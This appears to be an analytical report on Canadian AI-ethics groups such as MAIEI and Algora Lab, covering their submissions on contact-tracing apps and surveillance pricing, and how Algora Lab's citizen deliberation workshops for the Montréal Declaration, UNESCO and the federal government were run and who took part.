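An app like this is more useful when its users are diverse, because it can register a meeting only if both people have installed it. If 20% of people use the app and they mix at random, it covers 4% of meetings (0.2 × 0.2). At 60%, it covers 36%. An app that confuses older people, or that some communities don't trust, therefore loses proportionally much more coverage than users. People without it may also be the most exposed to the virus.

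COVI never came into use. The federal government chose a simpler app, COVID Alert, which launched in July 2020. It used a system from Apple and Google that told people about possible exposures without tracking their location, and it did not use AI to predict anyone's risk.

That outcome suited COVI's critics, but it isn't evidence that MAIEI caused it. MAIEI published its analysis in June, the same month the government announced its choice, and a government in a hurry had obvious reasons to prefer a simpler app.

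### Surveillance pricing

MAIEI's most recent work with Parliament is its opening statement to the House of Commons ethics committee, for a study of AI in algorithmic pricing. MAIEI's website featured the statement by early December 2026. Witnesses usually read out such a statement before MPs question them, so MAIEI very probably testified. The listing has no date, but the committee was hearing witnesses on the subject throughout the second half of November.

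*When Governments Let Algorithms Decide Prices* (Butalid, May 2026) shows MAIEI's views on surveillance pricing, which means using someone's personal data, such as what they bought last month, to estimate how much they will pay and set their price accordingly. Butalid distinguishes this from a public sale and from the higher fares that ride-hailing apps charge everyone in a snowstorm. He praises Manitoba's government for introducing legislation to stop retailers from using personal data to raise prices for particular customers, and criticises Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, for refusing to do the same.

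Ford argued that competition keeps prices down. Butalid replies that competition offers "no protection" here, because shoppers can't see what anyone else is paying. This is too strong, since a shopper can notice that another store is cheaper without knowing what a neighbour pays. Butalid's better argument is that the algorithms learn to charge more to people who have few alternatives, and competition does little for people who, for example, can't easily travel to another store.

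Butalid's evidence that grocery stores already use surveillance pricing is thin. He cites an American investigation that found Instacart, the delivery company, charged customers prices that differed by up to 23% for identical groceries. Random price tests would produce the same pattern without using anyone's personal data. When the committee asked, Air Canada, Ticketmaster, Amazon and Walmart said they don't use surveillance pricing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Air Canada, Amazon, Walmart among companies denying use of surveillance pricing* (2026), though they have an obvious interest in denying it. But Butalid also argues that governments should act before a practice becomes normal, and that argument holds even if surveillance pricing isn't common today.

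The federal government has been more cautious. In April, Liberal and Conservative MPs voted down a motion for a national ban. According to Global News, AI minister Evan Solomon told reporters that the government was "looking into" algorithmic pricing and supported transparency, but that the Competition Bureau would lead on any regulation. Butalid would probably be dissatisfied with this, since he thinks the bureau's existing tools are suited to collusion between companies, which is a different problem.

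Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne may act sooner. His *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee* (2026) explains that PIPEDA already requires meaningful consent and limits companies to purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. He also told MPs that he would write formal guidance on how the law applies to surveillance pricing, according to Global News' *Canadians should be warned when targeted by surveillance pricing* (2026).

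If Parliament eventually restricts the practice, MAIEI will have been one of many contributors to the debate. The New Democrats proposed the federal ban, and a large retail union has criticised these pricing systems. In a poll that Butalid cites, 52% of Canadians wanted a ban and another 31% wanted stricter regulation. For now, the statement to the committee also counts as "invited", though testifying to a parliamentary committee is a better opportunity than answering a public consultation.

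### Who gets a say in federal AI policy?

In October 2025, the federal government gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. Soon afterward, in Volume 7 of MAIEI's report, Butalid complained about 30-day consultations. One argument for moving quickly is that AI changes fast, so a strategy that takes two years to write may be out of date when it appears.

MAIEI's own history also complicates the complaint a little. It dated its reply to the OPC 34 days after that consultation opened, and by then it had gathered Montrealers' comments as well as its own. So a small group can consult the public in about a month. But MAIEI already had a community that was used to meeting, the OPC had invited it to take part, and the consultation allowed about 45 days in total. A tenants' association that had never discussed AI would have struggled to do the same.

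Mark Carney's government set up a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise the prime minister. In October 2026, the campaign AI by All called for permanent representation for civil-society groups, Indigenous peoples and equity-seeking communities in an open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. In its newsletter that month, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also asked who gets a say in a council "that advises for us".

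A seat on the council could matter more than a longer consultation, because council members may be able to influence which questions the government asks. The OPC had already chosen the eleven proposals and written the questions when it asked MAIEI for its opinion in 2020.

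## How do Algora Lab and other Montreal groups involve the public?

Algora Lab, the university laboratory that Dilhac directs, gathers small groups of people to discuss an invented but plausible use of AI. The organisers choose the case, and the participants identify its problems, decide which matter most and propose rules. The method comes from the Université de Montréal's 2018 workshops for the Montréal Declaration. The lab has since used it in consultations for UNESCO and the Canadian government.

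### How a workshop runs

The university launched the project in November 2017 with a draft declaration built on seven values. More than 500 people took part in about 15 workshops between February and October 2018. The two main formats were three-hour sessions in public libraries, open to anyone, and full-day sessions that mixed citizens with researchers, companies, unions and other organisations (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018, *Démarche et méthodologie*).

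A typical library session went like this:

1. The organisers spent half an hour explaining AI and the ethical questions it raises. They also handed out a booklet with the draft principles, a glossary and examples of possible measures.
2. Participants sat in groups of six to ten, each with a facilitator, and read a short story set in Quebec in 2025.
3. They wrote the ethical problems they saw on sticky notes, discussed them, and voted with coloured stickers for the most important.
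4. They proposed measures that Quebec could adopt between 2018 and 2020, such as a training course or a new public body.
5. Each group wrote the headline and first paragraph of an imaginary newspaper story from 2020, announcing one of its measures.
6. The facilitators presented every group's work to the whole room.

The newspaper story makes a group think about who would run its measure and how long it would take to set up. It also gives the organisers something more specific than a list of worries.

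### One scenario: the self-driving car

In one story, two Montreal boroughs have created a zone for self-driving cars. The cars travel at 25 km/h on most streets but can reach 50 km/h on a few main roads at rush hour, behind safety barriers. Their software is in "altruistic" mode, which protects the greatest number of people even if that means harming the passenger. Cyclists who resent the barriers protest by throwing themselves in front of the cars, knowing the software will protect them. Then a man secretly switches his wife's car to "selfish" mode because he loves her, and the car severely injures a protester.

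Eight people discussed this story at a Montreal library. They asked who would be responsible for an accident, whether someone could hack a whole fleet, and whether traffic would flow better in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. After about 45 minutes they voted for three priorities:

- the risk of hacking, which they filed under security, a principle they had added themselves
- unfair treatment, such as better settings for wealthier passengers
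- the loss of spontaneity and freedom of movement, along with location tracking

The group made six proposals, of which Dilhac and Abrassart describe three. One was training in road vigilance, modelled on the driving licence. Another was a committee representing different interests, which would decide how to handle accidents and injustices. The third was a review of the city's urban plan during the transition to self-driving cars. For its newspaper story, the group imagined Quebec's public libraries offering courses on self-driving transport, including how to get involved in the city's committee.

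Dilhac and Abrassart point out that public debate about these cars tends to focus on crashes, whereas this group gave more weight to fairness and freedom. That is a strength of the method. But the most forceful proposal, a committee with real power, became a topic in a library course. The setting may have contributed to this, since the group met in a library and the organisers believed that libraries would have a key role in responsible AI.

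### Why small groups, and what they changed

Dilhac and Abrassart defend their use of small groups partly with a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. If a question has a right answer and each person independently has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and larger groups do better. A majority of nine people will be right about 73% of the time if each has a 60% chance, but only about 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

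People who talk to each other no longer judge independently. The organisers accept this because they think good information and a moderated discussion will raise each person's chance of judging correctly above one half. They then repeat the exercise with many groups.

This works best for factual questions, such as whether someone could hack a fleet of cars. It is less helpful when people disagree about values, because there may be no right answer for the majority to find. And groups that read the same story and booklet may all make the same mistake.

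The Declaration grew from seven principles to ten after the workshops. Participants' concerns about bias and inequality led the organisers to split the draft's principle of justice into separate principles of diversity and equity. They also added principles of prudence and environmental sustainability. They included the participants' call for explainable decisions in the principle of democratic participation.

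This is fairly good evidence of public influence, because the text moved in the direction participants asked for. However, the organisers also drew on online questionnaires, written submissions and expert panels. Committees of experts then developed the workshops' ideas into recommendations, so it is hard to know which additions the experts would have made anyway.

### Algora Lab's guide

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Mai, Mörch and colleagues, 2021) adapts this approach for teachers, community representatives and others who want to hold their own deliberations. The guide begins by comparing an algorithm to a recipe. It then covers risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, presents the Declaration's ten principles, and lists ways to act on them, including laws, audits, training and codes of conduct.

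The guide distinguishes deliberation from consultation, in which officials collect opinions that people already hold. In a deliberation, people exchange arguments and may change their minds. They don't have to reach a consensus as long as they identify where they agree, where they differ and why. Participants are equals, must give reasons for their opinions, and may not dismiss an opinion offered in good faith without discussing it.

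The guide has no timetable for a workshop, so a teacher would have to take one from the 2018 report. It is also not neutral about the Declaration, which it calls "the most comprehensive AI ethics document to date". Dilhac led the drafting of both documents. A teacher who wants students to question the ten principles could also give them something by a critic.

### The UNESCO consultation

Algora Lab's largest exercise was the citizens' part of UNESCO's 2020 consultation on AI ethics. A group of experts had drafted 58 policy recommendations. The Quebec government contributed $65,000, and the organisers planned about 60 workshops in 25 countries (Mila, *Global consultation on AI ethics*, 2020). The workshops ran from July 15 to August 10 (Algora Lab, *ODAI UNESCO*, 2020), nearly all of them online because of the pandemic.

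The lab and Mila held fewer sessions than planned but reached more countries. According to the Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO’s Open Dialogue On AI* page, about 50 activities drew 611 participants from 54 countries. Only 287 of them took part in the 37 full deliberations, which each lasted two hours and 45 minutes. The other 324, more than half, attended 11 shorter sessions that were a cross between a deliberation and a webinar, and closer to consultations. The lab's team acknowledges in *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* that the shorter format let people express opinions but left less time to exchange arguments or reach a common decision.

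In the full workshops, participants read an illustrated story about AI in everyday life and compared it with the relevant part of UNESCO's draft. They asked whether the draft's recommendations addressed the main ethical problems in the story, were relevant to it, and could be applied in that setting.

The lab found local facilitators through academic, professional, diplomatic and personal contacts, and trained them. The facilitators then helped to recruit participants, led the discussions and wrote summaries. Working with local facilitators let participants speak their own language with someone who knew the local culture, but it also made the lab's reach depend heavily on its contacts' networks.

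The lab's team says its report contributed to the second version of UNESCO's draft. It highlights five points from the deliberations:

- inequalities of power between countries
- the importance of local circumstances when applying the recommendations
- discrimination against people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group
- additional recommendations on information and communication
- the emotional and relational effects of AI

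Participants evidently raised these points, but there is no good evidence that they caused any particular change to the draft. UNESCO also received more than 800 responses online and held regional meetings with more than 500 participants, some of whom may have asked for the same things. Settling the matter would require comparing the two drafts with the submissions from all three parts of the consultation.

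In October 2020 Algora Lab invited participants and the public to an online meeting about the changes to the draft. This was good practice, since people who take part in a consultation often never hear what came of it. UNESCO's member states adopted the final text in November 2021, according to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### The federal workshops

In spring 2021, Algora Lab and CIFAR helped the Canadian government's working group on public awareness hold 19 online workshops called "Open Dialogue: Artificial Intelligence in Canada". According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), 437 people took part, including 149 secondary school students. The working group, which Dilhac co-chaired, had already surveyed more than 1,200 people.

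In both the survey and the workshops, people were mostly positive about AI's general benefits to society but often less optimistic about particular uses in policing, justice or health. This supports the use of stories, because people can be more enthusiastic when asked about "AI" in general than they are about the systems they might encounter. Most participants also wanted more education about AI, especially on how to use it responsibly and assess it critically.

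The working group took its definition of deliberation almost word for word from Algora Lab's guide. The lab's work clearly influenced the wording of an official document, but it did not affect the law.

Web searches turn up no workshop or publication by Algora Lab from 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that the lab has become inactive, since small workshops often get little coverage online.

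### Who takes part?

All three exercises attracted an unusually well-educated group of people.

| Exercise | Sessions | Participants | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montréal Declaration, 2018 | About 15 | More than 500 | Mostly people with post-secondary education; many aged 19 to 34 |
| UNESCO, 2020 | 48 | 611 | 73% had a university degree |
| Federal workshops, 2021 | 19 | 437 | Adults had university-level education more often than the general population |

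The lab's team replies that it wanted to collect arguments and find out where they converged, not to recruit a representative sample of the world's population. This is a reasonable answer if the purpose is to discover problems that experts have missed, since a single participant can point one out. But the lab's guide also lists democratic legitimacy as a benefit of deliberation, and the answer is weaker for that purpose because people who were never likely to hear about a workshop have little reason to feel bound by its conclusions.

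In a franker assessment published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the working group called the absence of the people most likely to be affected by AI a "significant limitation". It obtained approval to continue its work with marginalised and Indigenous communities. Choosing participants by lottery and paying them for their time would also help, though it would cost more than an open invitation.

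Some Indigenous participants in the UNESCO consultation complained that UNESCO was including Indigenous people only as a token gesture, that the agenda was already fixed, and that their session came too late. The lab's team largely agreed. It knew of no earlier consultation aimed specifically at Indigenous peoples, and it had to send its report to UNESCO soon after the session. The team included the views of participants who were very critical of the draft in its report, but it could not involve them in writing the original.

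### Does deliberation make AI too easy to accept?

Some people who took part in or observed the Declaration's workshops asked whether drawing up principles for AI meant endorsing it. Dilhac and Abrassart reply that criticism alone will neither stop nor redirect technological innovation, so people should help steer it. This underestimates criticism. The American campaign against police surveillance, which Attard-Frost describes in Volume 7 of MAIEI's report, has led to bans in some places. When participants in a workshop discuss only how to use a system well, it can be harder for them to conclude that nobody should use it.

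Dilhac and Abrassart allow for that conclusion elsewhere. They discuss Melody, a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses, and ask whether a society should develop such a chatbot at all or spend the money on training more doctors. A facilitator could begin every workshop with this kind of question.

The search for agreement may also push out people who won't compromise. *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* describes an earlier consultation on nanotechnology in which one participant insisted that the technology's only purpose was to control living things for private interests. The organisers eventually excluded him and blamed their recruitment. To avoid this, Algora Lab encouraged its facilitators to report positions that the group could not reconcile. It also arranged separate sessions for women and non-binary people, for Mi'kmaq participants and for young people.

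The stories can also narrow the discussion. All 18 scenarios from the Declaration's first round of workshops were set in 2025, seven years ahead, although governments and companies were already using algorithms to make decisions about people. A story about the future lets participants discuss a problem before it becomes common, as the organisers intended. But it can also make harm seem hypothetical, and it leaves out people whom existing systems have treated badly. Organisers could fix this by pairing each story with a real case.

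Some stories also present the problem as a contest between a human and a machine, such as a doctor and an algorithm that disagree about a diagnosis. In practice, the result also depends on who collected the data, who bought the software and what the hospital tells its staff to do. The self-driving car story is better here because the husband, the traffic technicians and the city's barriers all contribute to the accident.

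The Montréal Declaration has no penalties for those who break it, unlike a professional code, under which an engineer can lose a licence. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Declaration's principles are not legal norms, but that governments can translate them into law. The workshop participants seem to have understood the problem, since every group's priorities included legal provisions, along with training for everyone and independent bodies to oversee AI. The organisers could pass on these requests but had no power to carry them out.

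### Community and labour groups

In 2018, two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, took the Declaration's discussions beyond the libraries to other public places. They held several two-hour sessions with shorter stories and freer conversation. At one session, in the Maison d'Haïti community centre, secondary school students discussed a smart refrigerator that encourages a family to eat better with retired people from the Saint-Michel neighbourhood.

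The group talked about cooking as a way of caring for people, with a "touch of love" that a machine might take away. According to Dilhac and Abrassart, nobody had raised this in the other consultations that used the same story. This small example supports the idea that different people notice different problems, since a well-attended session full of graduates could easily have missed this one.

In October 2018, about 50 elected officers and employees of different unions also met in Montreal to discuss how AI was changing work, according to the Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* page. The SFPQ, a union of Quebec public employees, organised the day, and the Declaration's team counted the participants among the contributors to its autumn workshops. Such people can speak for many workers, although an officer's priorities may differ from those of a member whose job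 is at risk.

At an earlier full-day workshop in Montreal, about ten researchers and specialists and one member of the public discussed a delivery company that might use AI to cut a third of its jobs. They imagined a government committee launching a $2 billion insurance fund, paid for by AI's productivity gains, to help people retrain and adapt. They added $10 billion over five years for digital literacy, faster updates to college and university courses, and support for workers' cooperatives.

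These ideas are ambitious, but the participants didn't have to fund them or persuade an employer to accept them. ACTRA got less than it wanted when it negotiated its AI rules for performers, but the agreement binds the producers who signed it. Deliberation is the better way to work out what people would want if they had time to think about it, but bargaining is more likely to get them part of it.

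### Present harms and advanced AI

ACTRA and the Maison d'Haïti discussions dealt with AI's effects on jobs, income and family life. People can judge these effects from their own experience, and a union already has members with a direct interest in them. AI safety groups such as Bengio's LawZero have no obvious equivalent membership, because the harm they most want to prevent has not happened to anyone yet. Their work is mainly technical, so their natural audience is researchers, AI companies and governments.

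Algora Lab's workshops have been much closer to the first kind of group. None of the Declaration's 18 scenarios is about an AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. The lab's guide for participants says that AI can do only the specific tasks it was developed for. That was a common description when the guide came out in 2021, but it is now out of date because a single model can write software, analyse images and hold a conversation.

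The workshop method could suit advanced AI quite well because it was designed for problems that may be a few years away. The half-hour introduction would be the difficult part. Anyone who has crossed a busy street knows something useful about self-driving cars, but participants would have to rely much more on experts to explain advanced AI, and the experts disagree about how dangerous it is. The organisers would need to present more than one view, or their choice of expert might decide the outcome.
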